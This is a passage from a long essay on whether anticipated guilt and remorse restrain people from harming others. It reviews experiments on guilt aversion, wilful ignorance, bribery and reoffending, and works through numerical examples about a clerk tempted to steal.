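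Bad feelings teach people what to avoid, which supports the reinforcement account of restraint, but people also choose acts for a purpose, which supports the agency account. The twinge complicates the dispute because the person feels it while deciding. If it only reminds him of a prediction, he doesn't need it once he has the prediction in mind. If its unpleasantness deters him, he is avoiding a present feeling as well as a future one.

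One of Baumeister and colleagues' arguments against direct causation, taken from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, is that emotions are not specific enough. Knowing that a man is afraid does not tell us whether he will run, listen to the weather forecast or sell his shares. This is a good argument against the idea that fear contains instructions for what to do, but restraint only requires that a feeling make one act less likely, whatever the person does instead. They also accept that emotions sometimes affect behaviour directly, though they argue that this is not the main function of emotions, so a feeling that evolved for learning could still stop a theft as a side effect.

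Experiments with "mood-freezing" pills provide better evidence. Sad people tend to be more helpful than others. In 1984, Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini gave some sad participants a placebo and told them it would keep their mood the same for an hour or two. Sadness did not make these participants more helpful, which suggests that sad people usually help because they expect it to cheer them up. In 2002, Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips used the same method with angry people, and anger no longer made them more aggressive.

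The frozen mood resembles the imaginary pill that removes guilt, because someone who believes that his mood cannot change should not expect to feel guilty. If expected guilt had been restraining the angry participants, the placebo should have made them more aggressive, but it removed the effect of anger on aggression. In that setting, the relief people expected from aggression seems to have mattered more than any guilt they expected, so expected feelings can encourage harm as well as prevent it.

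### What a count of significant results shows

Baumeister and colleagues also report a search of more than 4,000 articles in a leading psychology journal, which found nearly 400 tests of whether a currently felt emotion explained how a situation affected people's behaviour or judgement. For example, researchers who had found that social rejection makes people more aggressive tested whether distress at the rejection accounted for the aggression. Only 17% of the tests on behaviour and 18% of those on judgement were statistically significant. Of the far fewer tests of anticipated emotion, 90% were significant. A later meta-analysis by the psychologist Nathan DeWall and his colleagues, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016), found similar rates of 22% for current emotion and 87% for anticipated emotion.

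These percentages do not measure how often emotions affect behaviour. A test can miss a real effect, especially if the effect is small or the study has few participants, and about 5% of tests come out significant when there is no effect at all. If *s* is the share of tests in which the effect is real, and power is the chance of detecting a real effect, then

share significant = *s* × power + (1 − *s*) × 0.05.

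If the tests had 80% power, a 22% rate of significant results means that the effect was real in about 23% of them. With 50% power, the figure is about 38%, and with 22% power, the effect could have been real in every test. We therefore cannot tell from the count whether current emotions matter occasionally or nearly always. The rate is well above the 5% expected by chance, which suggests that they matter sometimes, unless many null results went unpublished.

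Some unsuccessful tests of anticipated emotion probably went unpublished. For 87% of tests to succeed, the studies would have needed an average power of 87% even if anticipated emotion had a real effect every time, and that is high for this field. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that authors or journals often wanted tests of current emotion to rule it out as an explanation, in which case a null result helps the paper. A researcher who measures expected guilt is more likely to hope that it explains the behaviour, so a null result may leave her with nothing to publish.

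Most tests of this kind also rely on correlations between what people report feeling and what they do. Someone who has already decided not to steal may say she would feel guilty if she stole, because that is how she explains her decision to herself. Studies that change what people expect to feel are more informative. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) combined 38 such studies of health choices and found small but consistent changes in behaviour. So predictions about feelings do seem to affect what people do, at least when the person choosing is usually the one who stands to suffer most.

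People often predict their own guilt and remorse badly. Dore et al. (2016) describe a consistent finding that people overestimate how strongly they will react to future events, particularly unfamiliar ones. Few people have killed, so many may expect more remorse than they would feel. This mistake protects others when the expected remorse restrains someone from killing.

A man who spares his rival partly to avoid guilt might kill the rival if he learned he would feel less guilt than he expected. With lesser harms, such as shoplifting, a person can find out whether they feel less guilt than they expected by trying it once.

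### Guilt about disappointing someone

Economists have a precise model of anticipated guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) based theirs on a remark by Baumeister and two colleagues that guilt depends on failing to live up to other people's expectations. In its simplest form,

utility = money − sensitivity × shortfall.

The shortfall is how much less the other person gets than she expected, or zero if she gets at least what she expected. A sensitivity of 1.5 means that someone would give up £1.50 to avoid disappointing another person by £1.

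Suppose Anna and Ben have £5 each. Anna can keep hers, or she can give it to Ben, in which case the experimenter tops up the total to £20. Ben then either splits the £20 equally or keeps it all. If Anna thinks he will split it with probability q, she expects £10q. Splitting gives Ben £10 and disappoints nobody. Keeping everything is worth

20 − sensitivity × 10q

to him, so he splits the money if his sensitivity multiplied by q is more than 1. Here is what he does if his sensitivity is 1.5 and he knows what Anna expects.

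| Chance Anna gives to a split | What she expects | Ben's guilt if he keeps it all | Value to Ben of keeping it all | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Keeps it |
| 60% | £6 | 9 | 11 | Keeps it |
| 80% | £8 | 12 | 8 | Splits it |

If Ben promises to split the money, Anna's estimate might rise from 50% to 80%. Ben knows that she now expects more, so he would feel guiltier keeping the money, and he splits it although nobody can enforce his promise. If his sensitivity to guilt is below 1, he keeps the money whatever Anna expects. If it is 2 or more, he always splits it, because Anna, if she cares only about money, would hand over her £5 only if she expected more than £5 back. Anna may trust Ben because he is prone to guilt, so his guilt can earn him money.

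Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, let people send messages before playing a game like this and recorded their beliefs. Promises increased cooperation, and the results were consistent with people trying to live up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. But people might also have kept their promises to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the experiment with a double-blind procedure meant to rule out that motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones, so people apparently keep such promises even without an outside audience.

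It is less clear whether they do so because of the other person's expectations. In a follow-up, *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let people send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing. People behaved much as they did when they could send no messages. Charness and Dufwenberg thought this mainly supported guilt aversion, perhaps because such a promise does little to raise anyone's expectations. They also found some sign that people dislike lying.

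*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the effect of promises from the effect of expectations by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partners did not know about the switch, so those who had been promised something still expected to get it. Players were less likely to honour another player's promise than their own, although the person they would disappoint expected just as much. Vanberg concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake.

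In *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues raised a more basic problem. Earlier experiments had found that people who think others expect more from them also give more. But a generous person may assume that most people are generous too, and therefore expect generosity, which psychologists call a false consensus effect. In that case, Ben thinks Anna expects him to share because he already plans to, rather than the other way round.

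To avoid this problem, Ellingsen and colleagues asked recipients what they expected and passed the answers to the people deciding how much to give. They did this in two versions of the trust game and in a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide some money. In all three experiments, the correlation between what recipients expected and what they got was close to zero.

A defender of the model could reply that some people may give more to avoid disappointing a stranger, while others give less because they think her expectations are presumptuous, and the two effects could cancel out. If so, expectations do not reliably restrain selfishness.

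The model is also a poor account of guilt about serious harm. A mugger's victim who knows the neighbourhood may expect to lose everything in her purse. If she does, she has lost no more than she expected, so the model predicts that the mugger will feel no guilt. It would be strange if people felt less guilty about robbing those who had learned to expect it. Ellingsen and colleagues' results therefore count against one idea of what people feel guilty about, but anticipated guilt could still restrain people who expect to feel guilty about doing wrong.

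A good fit between the formula and people's choices also doesn't show that they are avoiding a feeling. Ben would make the same choices if he expected to feel nothing but preferred not to let Anna down, so the last term, which economists call "guilt", could instead represent concern for Anna.

### Information, guilt and shame in 20 countries

*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that varied what people knew about the harm they would do. The 7,978 participants played versions of the dictator game for real money. One option paid the participant the most but was worse for an anonymous stranger. The other, which the researchers call prosocial because it benefits someone else, paid both people the same amount and left the participant with slightly less.

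Some participants saw what each option would do to the stranger and chose in private. Others could choose without finding out, although finding out was free. The researchers expected guilt to influence this second group less, because they could avoid knowing that they had hurt anyone. In a third version, meant to arouse shame, participants had full information and knew that the researchers would publish their choices online for the other participants to see.

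According to the University of Amsterdam, where some of the researchers work, 60% of informed participants chose the prosocial option, compared with 41% of those who could avoid the information. The difference appeared in all 20 countries. Making choices public had almost no effect, even among people more prone to shame. *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this effect fell within a range the researchers defined in advance as negligible.

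The result on shame probably does not extend to being seen by people one knows, because the audience was strangers who saw only pseudonyms. The clerk's colleagues know her name and will see her again. In a smaller experiment, Regner (2021, *What's Behind Image?*) found that people prone to shame gave more when their choice was public and others could identify them.

The larger difference, 19 percentage points, is good evidence that information affects behaviour but weaker evidence about guilt. A person who cared about the stranger but never felt guilty would also be more likely to choose the prosocial option after learning that the alternative hurt someone. The experiment varied information, so guilt's role in the effect is an inference.

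The researchers also gave participants a questionnaire about how they would feel if they lied, damaged property or committed fraud. Those more prone to guilt responded more strongly to information. But *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, Molho's own summary of the research, explains that the score measured guilt relative to shame, so someone could score high partly because she feels little shame. People prone to guilt may also care more about strangers, and that concern could explain their response.

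*Are Guilt-Prone Power-Holders Less Corrupt?* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for bribes. In the study, 1,613 Chinese students each played an arbitrator whom another player (who did not really exist) tried to bribe. In one version, the other player wanted approval for changing a failed test score, and in the other, he wanted to keep money meant for a children's charity. For each additional unit of guilt-proneness, the odds of accepting the bribe were about a third lower. For example, if half the students with a given guilt-proneness score accepted, about 40% of those one unit higher would.

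Students were also much less likely to accept a bribe when the charity would lose the money. The link with guilt-proneness seemed stronger in that version, but the difference in strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the number of victims and estimated how much weight each person gave to the victims' losses. They concluded that guilt-prone people took fewer bribes partly because they cared more about others' suffering.

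Their measure of guilt-proneness also covers more than feelings. It averages how badly people say they would judge their own behaviour after a private misdeed and how likely they say they would be to make amends. Someone who calmly repairs any damage she does would therefore score fairly high. So these findings fit the view that expected guilt makes people refuse bribes, but they fit the view that concern for victims produces both the refusal and the guilt at least as well.

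### Avoiding the knowledge instead of the harm

If people refrain from harm only to avoid guilt, they can sometimes get what they want with less guilt by not finding out about the harm, which is called wilful ignorance. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang demonstrated this in a 2007 experiment. Participants could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5. When they knew these payoffs, about three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew their own payoffs, but the other person's might be swapped, so that taking $6 left that person $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but many did not. In cases where taking $6 did leave the other person $1, fewer than half chose the equal split.

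Molho's summary cites a later meta-analysis that found the same effect in Western samples, and her own experiment also found it in countries such as Egypt, Indonesia and Kenya.

The calculation behind this is odder than it looks. Suppose the selfish option is worth 1 more to a person than the fair one, there is a 50% chance that it hurts the other player, and knowingly hurting him would cause her 4 units of guilt. If she looks first, half the time she learns that it is harmless and gains 1, and half the time she takes the fair option and gains nothing. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 on average. If she takes the selfish option without looking, she gets

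1 − *k*,

where *k* is the guilt she expects to feel about what she may have done. Ignorance is the better choice for her if *k* is less than 0.5. But a 50% chance of 4 units of guilt should give *k* = 2, in which case she would look. So ignorance pays only if not knowing reduces her guilt to less than a quarter of what the odds warrant.

Someone who cared about the other player, rather than about her own guilt, would have no such reason to stay ignorant. If she counts hurting him as a loss of 4 units whether or not she learns of it, taking the selfish option without looking is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average, and looking is worth 0.5. She looks, because the information helps her avoid hurting him. People who avoid free information therefore resemble the man who takes the guilt pill, in that they prevent their own guilt without making the victim any better off.

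The share of prosocial choices in Molho and colleagues' data fell from 60% to 41%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that about a third of the people who behaved well when they knew the facts would not do so if they could avoid knowing them. This is only a rough estimate. Some participants may have skipped the information because they were in a hurry. Others may sincerely think it less bad to risk harming someone than to harm them knowingly, a position found in many moral views.

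Regner's experiment suggests that other excuses have a similar effect. People prone to guilt gave more in the ordinary version of his game, but guilt-proneness did not explain giving when players had an excuse to be selfish.

Anticipated guilt will therefore protect some potential victims better than others. A man who wants to avoid guilt is unlikely to forget a neighbour he has stabbed, but he can easily avoid learning who made his shirt, or what happened to the village after he signed the order to shell it. He can then escape the guilt while still doing the harm. Molho and colleagues recommend making it harder for people to avoid such information. That would help with buyers and investors who would rather not know, but it wouldn't restrain someone who already knows about the harm and doesn't mind it.

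### Telling people that they will feel guilty

Another obvious remedy is to remind people of the guilt they will feel. Schneider, Zaval and colleagues tested this online with 987 Americans in *The influence of anticipated pride and guilt on pro-environmental decision making* (2017). They asked some participants to think about the guilt they might feel after a bad choice, and others about the pride they might feel after a good one. For some, the prompt was a sentence at the top of the screen, while others imagined their feelings about five choices or wrote a short essay. A control group got no prompt.

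Everyone then chose between an old-fashioned sofa in sustainable bamboo fabric and a more modern one made with harsh chemicals. They also picked environmentally friendly extras for a flat, each of which would add $3 to the monthly rent, and said what they intended to do over the next month. These choices were hypothetical, but participants could also give some or all of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity, and one participant did receive the bonus.

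| | Pride prompt | No prompt | Guilt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the sustainable sofa | 60% | 59% | 49% |
| Extras chosen, out of 14 | 5.25 | 5.14 | 4.72 |
| Average donation | $2.88 | $2.47 | $2.79 |

People who had thought about guilt did significantly worse than people who had thought about pride on every measure except donations. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the guilt prompts provoked reactance, which is resistance to what feels like pressure. People may dislike a stranger telling them that they are about to fail morally, and may refuse to change.

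The evidence that guilt prompts did harm is weaker, because the guilt group never differed significantly from the control group. The difference in sofa choices came closest to significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also designed the experiment mainly to compare pride with guilt. In the only decision that involved real money, the guilt group gave slightly more than the control group, though that difference could also be due to chance.

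The prompts also hardly changed how guilty people expected to feel, with average ratings of 2.51 after a guilt prompt and 2.13 after a pride prompt. The guilt prompts may have annoyed people without convincing them that they would feel guilty. If so, the experiment shows a problem with pressuring people to feel guilty, and a person who did expect guilt might still have bought the bamboo sofa.

The wider research on guilt appeals is mixed. The review *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* covers effects ranging from attempts to repair the harm to backlash. According to work Schneider and colleagues cite, people resist more when they notice that a message is using guilt to persuade them, and appeals work better when they suggest a way to make amends. A clerk who anticipates guilt on her own may respond differently from one prompted by her employer's poster, because she has nobody to resent for the thought.

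## Remorse after the act and the next offence

Suppose the clerk takes £20 from her colleague's handbag after all. That evening she hears that the money was for a child's birthday present, and she feels sick about it. Her remorse can protect people only by changing what she does later. It might simply act as a penalty for stealing, as in the calculation where a learner stopped after three penalties. But most people who value remorse think it also makes a person care more about whoever she hurt, try to put things right, and behave better at the next opportunity.

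### Noticing the harm and learning from it

The clerk feels remorse only because she heard about the birthday present. Ent and Baumeister point out in *The Functions of Guilt* (2016) that people often do not realise they have hurt someone until the victim protests. Even when they do know, they may see little to learn from. In one study the paper describes, people wrote about a time they were the victim and a time they were the perpetrator. As perpetrators, they tended to describe the harm as an isolated, understandable incident partly due to circumstances. A clerk who tells herself she was short of money that week may feel bad and still see no reason to change.

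In another study, people wrote about a time when they had felt guilty. Of these people, 40% indicated that they had learned a lesson, and a little over 20% that they had changed their behaviour as a result. These figures are only a rough guide, because some people may have changed without mentioning it, and others may have claimed a change that did not last.

Guilt also seems to be most common where people already have other reasons to behave well. Of more than 100 stories about one person making another feel guilty, 93% involved a close relationship and only one involved a stranger. Strangers rarely get the chance to make each other feel guilty, so the stories do not show that people feel no guilt towards them. But a burglar who never meets the householder does not face the reproach that often prompts guilt.

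### Giving the victim more weight

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that guilt changes how much a person weighs someone else's welfare against her own. The blogger Yvain's essay *Guilt* discusses their example of a woman who does not share her food with her sister. The sister goes hungry and falls ill, and a burst of guilt makes the woman reconsider her decision.

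Suppose that a person does something harmful if

gain to herself > weight × harm to the other person.

Stealing benefits the clerk by 4 and harms her colleague by 10. If she gives her colleague's welfare a weight of 0.3, she steals, because her gain of 4 is more than the weighted harm of 3. If remorse raises the weight to 0.5, the weighted harm becomes 5 and she leaves the bag alone. The higher weight also changes how she treats her colleague in other ways. Perhaps she has been leaving her colleague the worst shifts, which benefits the clerk by 2 and harms the colleague by 5. She stops when the weight rises to 0.5, because the weighted harm rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If remorse had only added a penalty for stealing, she would have kept leaving her colleague the worst shifts.

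But the clerk may have reformed simply because she learned how much her colleague lost. Suppose she gave her colleague a weight of 0.5 all along, but thought the colleague would lose only 5. She stole because her gain of 4 was more than 2.5, and stopped when she learned that the true loss was 10, which counted as 5 to her. In that case the information was enough to change her, and anyone could have given it to her before the theft. As with the hot stove, the pain and the information usually arrive together, so we cannot tell which of them changed a thief who reformed after meeting his victim.

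Guilt can also lower the weight. Ent and Baumeister explain that people sometimes get rid of guilt by denying responsibility or by thinking less of the person they hurt. If the clerk decides that her colleague is a snob who can easily afford the loss, the weight might fall from 0.3 to 0.2. She would then steal for any gain over 2, instead of only for gains over 3, so her wish to stop feeling guilty would make the next theft more likely. Even if the weight rises, it may rise only for this colleague, which would not protect the people at her next job.

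Yvain doubts that revaluation is the whole purpose of guilt. A prince who kills his brother for the throne may feel guilty even though his plan worked, so it is unclear what he has to correct. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the prince may have underestimated how much his brother mattered to him.

Guilty people punish themselves, give up pleasures and tell others how terrible they feel. This is harder to explain, since none of it is necessary for changing a weight. Disaster survivors may feel guilty even when they made no bad decision. Yvain suggests that guilt reassures others. He imagines a lawyer who gets electric shocks from a small angel on his shoulder whenever he cheats. Clients trust this lawyer because the shocks would outweigh anything he could gain by cheating.

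On this theory, the pain is useful mainly because the lawyer and his clients expect it, and he need not learn anything from it afterwards. The theory also implies that guilt should have a limit, since an animal that could never bring itself to cheat would miss the rare occasions when cheating brought a very large benefit. Yvain derived some predictions from the theory but knew of no tests of them. One is that a man should feel guiltier about his brother's fatal fall if they were hiking alone than if there were witnesses. Guilt could both reassure others and change how much weight a person gives to others, so evidence for one theory would not refute the other.

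### Repair at someone else's expense

A remorseful person wants to undo the harm, but she may not want to give up anything of her own to do it. In *What Is Moral About Guilt?*, De Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues (2011) ran experiments in which guilty participants could benefit the person they had wronged, a third person or themselves. Earlier research had mostly involved only two people, so whatever the victim gained had to come from the guilty person. With a third person present, guilt led participants to give more to the victim, but they took the extra from the third person's share rather than their own.

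For example, a guilty person who would normally split £30 equally three ways might keep £10 but give £15 to the victim and £5 to a bystander. The victim gains £5 at the bystander's expense, and the guilty person gives up nothing. The clerk might likewise make it up to her colleague by giving her the best shifts and leaving the worst ones to a temp. A researcher who asked only the colleague would conclude that remorse had made the clerk kinder.

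Guilt-prone people may also bend rules for someone they want to spare. In an experiment by Ent and Baumeister, participants rolled a die in private to decide whether another person would watch internet videos or proofread a passage from a statistics book. Highly guilt-prone participants reported the pleasant task more often than expected by chance, so some of them presumably lied. Ent and Baumeister see this as a small wrong that serves a greater good, which seems fair when so little is at stake. Such a lie would matter more if an official told it to help a relative he felt he had let down.

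Some people punish themselves instead of repairing the harm they did. If parents or teachers act as if suffering makes up for a wrong, a child may learn that he only has to feel miserable enough. As an adult, he may feel wretched for a week and then consider himself forgiven, without returning what he took or asking himself why he took it. The misery might still deter him from repeating a wrong that is simple and easy to avoid.

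### Guilt and shame among people leaving jail

In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez tested whether guilt predicts later crime. They measured how prone 476 newly arrived jail inmates were to guilt, to shame and to blaming other people or circumstances. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and obtained official arrest records for 446. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the interviewers asked about new arrests and about crimes for which the inmates had not been caught. Inmates more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release.

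This is better evidence than a survey that asks about guilt and crimes at the same time, because the new offences cannot have caused the earlier answers. Asking about undetected crimes also helps, since guilt might otherwise seem to prevent crime when it only made people more careful to avoid arrest. But guilt-prone inmates may differ from others in many ways, such as having more concern for other people or steadier families to return to. The researchers also did not interview about 30% of the original group, and people who have gone back to crime may be harder to find. The arrest records reduce this problem because they cover about 94% of the group, but they miss crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

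The study used a questionnaire to measure a general tendency to feel guilty, not remorse for a particular crime. Tangney, Stuewig and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Jail Inmates’ Proneness to Shame and Guilt*, tested the questionnaire on 550 inmates held on felony charges. It describes situations, and people report how they would probably react, with separate scores for guilt and shame. Like the measure in Hu and colleagues' bribery experiments, questionnaires of this kind often count wanting to make amends as part of guilt, so the result doesn't show whether the painful part of guilt makes the difference.

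Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez found that shame was related to reoffending in two opposite ways. Inmates who were prone to shame tended to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But when they adjusted for blaming others, shame predicted less reoffending. These effects can cancel out. If shame lowered reoffending by 5 percentage points directly but raised it by 5 points through blaming others, people prone to shame would reoffend as often as everyone else.

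The Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense* reports that inmates who felt shame and did not blame others were less likely to return to jail. The wish to hide accounted for most of this link. Perhaps people who want to hide avoid the friends with whom they used to commit crimes, but this is a guess, because the researchers did not vary anyone's shame or blame.

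Tangney had previously described guilt as productive and shame as counterproductive, because people find it harder to change who they are than what they do. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, a critique of this research, notes that she and Stuewig thought some shame was better than none in "extreme populations", where the alternative may be psychopathy, and asks why this should apply only to such populations. This is a good question because, in the jail study, how people responded to their shame seems to have mattered more than whether they felt it.

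### Remorse that offenders express

Courts and parole boards cannot observe remorse directly, so they rely on what offenders say and how they behave. The largest body of evidence on whether these signs predict reoffending concerns sexual offenders. In *The Characteristics of Persistent Sexual Offenders* (2005), Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon combined 82 studies covering 29,450 people. Deviant sexual interests and a generally antisocial way of life were the main predictors of another sexual offence. Denying the crime and lacking empathy for the victim had little or no relation to sexual reoffending, although treatment programmes commonly tried to change both.

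This is a serious problem for anyone who would release an offender because he seems sorry, but it is weaker evidence about remorse itself. An offender may deny his crime out of deep shame, or admit everything without caring. Clinicians also judge empathy partly from what offenders say, and offenders know that the right answers may help them.

Offenders who feign remorse in the hope of a shorter sentence could make expressed remorse a much weaker predictor of reoffending than felt remorse. Suppose 40% of offenders feel remorse, and 20% of them reoffend, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose also that 90% of those who feel remorse express it, and 60% of those who don't feel it express it too. Then 30% of offenders who express remorse would reoffend, compared with about 37% of those who don't express it.

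| | Share who really feel remorse | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders who express remorse | 50% | 30% |
| Offenders who do not | 14% | 37% |

Felt remorse is associated with a difference of 20 percentage points in reoffending, and expressed remorse with a difference of only 7. Researchers could easily miss a 7-point difference in a small study. A weak link between expressed remorse and reoffending is therefore compatible with either a strong link between felt remorse and reoffending or no link at all. A parole board can observe only expressed remorse.

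Observers may be poor at judging who is remorseful. The legal scholar Susan Bandes argued in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) that no evidence showed that anyone could accurately evaluate remorse in a courtroom. A defendant may look blank because he is frightened, ill or medicated, and an innocent defendant has no crime to feel remorse for.

Questionnaires do not reliably distinguish sincere remorse from feigned remorse. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* reports evidence that offenders felt more guilt after mediation with their victims. The researchers measured guilt before and after mediation with six statements, such as "I feel guilty" and "I feel regret". The answers were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 before and 0.85 after). But consistency does not show that the answers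 are sincere, because someone who wanted to seem sorry would agree with all six.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of remorse. In Yvain's story, a rival lawyer glues a plastic angel to her shoulder and attracts just as many clients, until the first lawyer overcharges someone and whips himself in the town square. To keep up the pretence, she would have to do the same after every swindle, so she might as well be honest. Courts can consider less painful sacrifices, such as repayment. A thief who returns the money before anyone suspects him gives up what an unrepentant thief would have kept. But repayment costs a rich man little and may be impossible for a poor one, so it can also mislead.

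### The case against guilt

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *7 reasons not to feel bad about yourself when you have acted immorally* that guilt can be an obstacle to good behaviour. She says people can repair a wrong and change their ways without feeling guilty, and can feel terrible every time they cheat on a spouse and still go on cheating. Both observations are true, but neither shows that guilt has no effect, just as the clerk's occasional thefts didn't show that her dread had no effect.

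Véliz's better argument is that guilt preoccupies someone with how awful he is, which leaves him less attention for whoever he hurt. He may also avoid thinking about injustice because it makes him feel bad about himself. And if he concludes that he is selfish, he may find it harder to imagine behaving unselfishly. She would have him feel regret instead, by which she means wishing he had acted differently, intending to repair the damage and resolving not to do it again.

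Much of this dispute is about words, because Véliz defines guilt as a bad feeling focused on condemning oneself, which she acknowledges Tangney calls shame. Her "regret" is close to what most psychologists call guilt, and it includes most of what ordinary people mean by remorse. The jail study partly supports her, since guilt about behaviour predicted less crime while the results for shame were mixed.

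When a reader suggested that people may behave well because they anticipate guilt, Véliz answered that anticipated regret could have the same effect. She therefore seems to accept that expecting to feel bad can restrain people, and to object only to self-condemnation. Another reader pointed out that someone disappointed in his own conduct can lower his standards instead of improving. A man who walks past a beggar, for example, can decide that the beggar would only have spent the money on beer. Véliz agreed, but thought any account of moral development has this problem. Regret does seem no less vulnerable to it than guilt.

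Another critic of guilt narrows the dispute further, because he considers the first pang useful. He had arranged to see his girlfriend at nine, but something else ran late, and he did not ring her because there was no convenient moment. When he got home at eleven, she was sitting on the bed, worried. He felt as if someone had punched him in the stomach, because he saw that her evening had been far worse than the slight awkwardness of a phone call would have been. He advises people to drop the regret that can follow for days, since they can learn the lesson at once.

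This is good advice for a missed phone call. After a more complicated wrong, a person may need to go over what happened several times before he understands it, and lingering discomfort may keep him thinking about it. The victim may also want some sign that he took the matter seriously. The critic replies that he prefers friends who let him improve quickly to friends who want to see him suffer. That is reasonable if he does improve, but his girlfriend can't know at eleven o'clock whether he will.

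Opponents of guilt also recommend treating repeated failures as experiments that show what does not work. This makes sense for someone who keeps putting off his essays. But if a man keeps hitting his wife, each failure injures her, and she should not have to wait for him to find a method that works.

Some people worry that they would do horrible things if they felt no guilt. Opponents tend to think this unlikely, because a person's other reasons for behaving well would remain. They are probably right about most people who ask for help with excessive guilt, since these people are likely to be conscientious. But the remaining reasons can be too weak. In the pill example, the man who cared about his rival, but not enough to spare him unless he expected to feel guilty, would be wrong to think himself harmless.

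### How much remorse is worth having

Like dread, remorse is worth having only if it prevents more suffering than it causes. But a person feels dread whenever she considers the act, and remorse only if she goes ahead, so the better remorse prevents further offences, the less suffering it causes in total.

Suppose again that each theft causes its victim 50 units of suffering, and that the clerk, if she felt no remorse, would steal 30 more times in her life. The total suffering is

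number of thefts × (harm to the victim + remorse).

Here is how it might change with the strength of her remorse.

| Remorse after each theft | Further thefts | Victims' suffering | Clerk's remorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 10 | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| 200 | 8 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

Remorse of 10 units does only harm, because she feels bad after every theft and still steals as often as before. Stronger remorse can therefore be better than milder remorse, as with dread, but at 200 units the total is higher than with no remorse.

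The loss at 10 units depends on the assumption that weak remorse prevents nothing. Temptations vary in strength, so even mild remorse might tip a few decisions. To be worth having, remorse of 10 units would have to prevent more than five of the 30 thefts. In general, remorse is worth its cost if

remorse per theft < harm per theft × thefts prevented / thefts that still happen.

If remorse halves the number of thefts, it is worthwhile as long as the remorse from each theft hurts the thief less than the theft hurts the victim. The limit is much higher for worse crimes. If an assault causes 5,000 units of suffering and remorse prevents one assault in ten, remorse is worthwhile if it causes less than about 556 units of suffering for each assault still committed.

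The most effective remorse may cause no suffering. If the clerk expected 200 units of remorse and this stopped her every time, she would never feel it, just as nobody pays a fine that deters everyone. The objection to disproportionate guilt therefore applies to people who feel it often, either because they keep offending or because they feel guilty about things that harm nobody.

The same calculation can test the critics' advice to keep the first pang and drop the rest. Suppose the clerk feels 10 of her 40 units of misery on the first evening and 30 over the following week, and that the first evening alone would have reduced her thefts to 10. The week of misery then prevents no further thefts, and removing it lowers the total from 900 to 600. But if she would have forgotten the lesson without that week, removing it raises the total to 1,800.

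Remorse is also harshest on people who already care. The clerk steals 10 times and feels 40 units of remorse each time, while a callous man steals 30 times and feels 1 unit each time. For every unit of suffering they cause, she suffers 0.8 and he suffers 0.02, so remorse is 40 times harsher on her as a punishment. This is unfair if wrongdoers ought to suffer in proportion to the harm they do, but it may still be useful, since in this example remorse has already prevented 20 of her thefts.

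The unevenness matters more if somebody tries to make everyone feel guiltier. Suppose a campaign doubles both thieves' remorse. The callous man now feels 2 units per theft and still steals 30 times, which adds 30 units of suffering and protects nobody. The clerk now feels 80 units per theft and steals nine times instead of 10, which spares one victim 50 units but raises her total remorse from 400 to 720. The campaign increases total suffering by 300 units, and almost all of the added remorse falls on the clerk, who was already trying to stop. A fine announced in advance would cost both thieves the same amount, and it could deter the callous man even though he does not mind what he did.

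## Experiments that raise or lower the feeling

The jail inmates who were prone to guilt reoffended less, but they may also have cared more about other people, and following them for longer would not separate the two explanations. A researcher can better separate them by randomly assigning some people to a treatment that weakens or strengthens only the feeling, then giving everyone the same chance to do harm.

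No treatment changes just one feeling. A drug that dulls fear may also make people sleepy or careless. Researchers also can't test whether a calmed volunteer is more likely to kill, so they have studied cheating on tests, electric shocks for money, and opinions about imaginary killings. Opinions are the weakest evidence about restraint. In the experiment with the mice, for example, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did.

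### Tranquillisers and cheating

The American psychologist Stanley Schachter thought an emotion has two parts, bodily arousal and an interpretation of it. On this theory, a person feels a pounding heart as guilt when he blames it on something wrong he is doing. A drug that kept the heart from pounding should therefore weaken guilt and make wrongdoing easier.

Schachter and a colleague named Ono tested whether arousal affects cheating among college students, and Schachter and Bibb Latané reported the result in 1964. According to Macmillan Learning's *The Two-Factor Theory of Emotion*, a teaching exercise, the students graded their own psychology exams in complete privacy. They did not know that the experimenter had given them either adrenaline, which increases arousal, or chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser that reduces it. Dienstbier (1984), in *The role of emotion in moral socialization*, reports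 that the students on chlorpromazine cheated more. He gives no percentages, so his account does not show whether the drug led only a few students to cheat or most of them.

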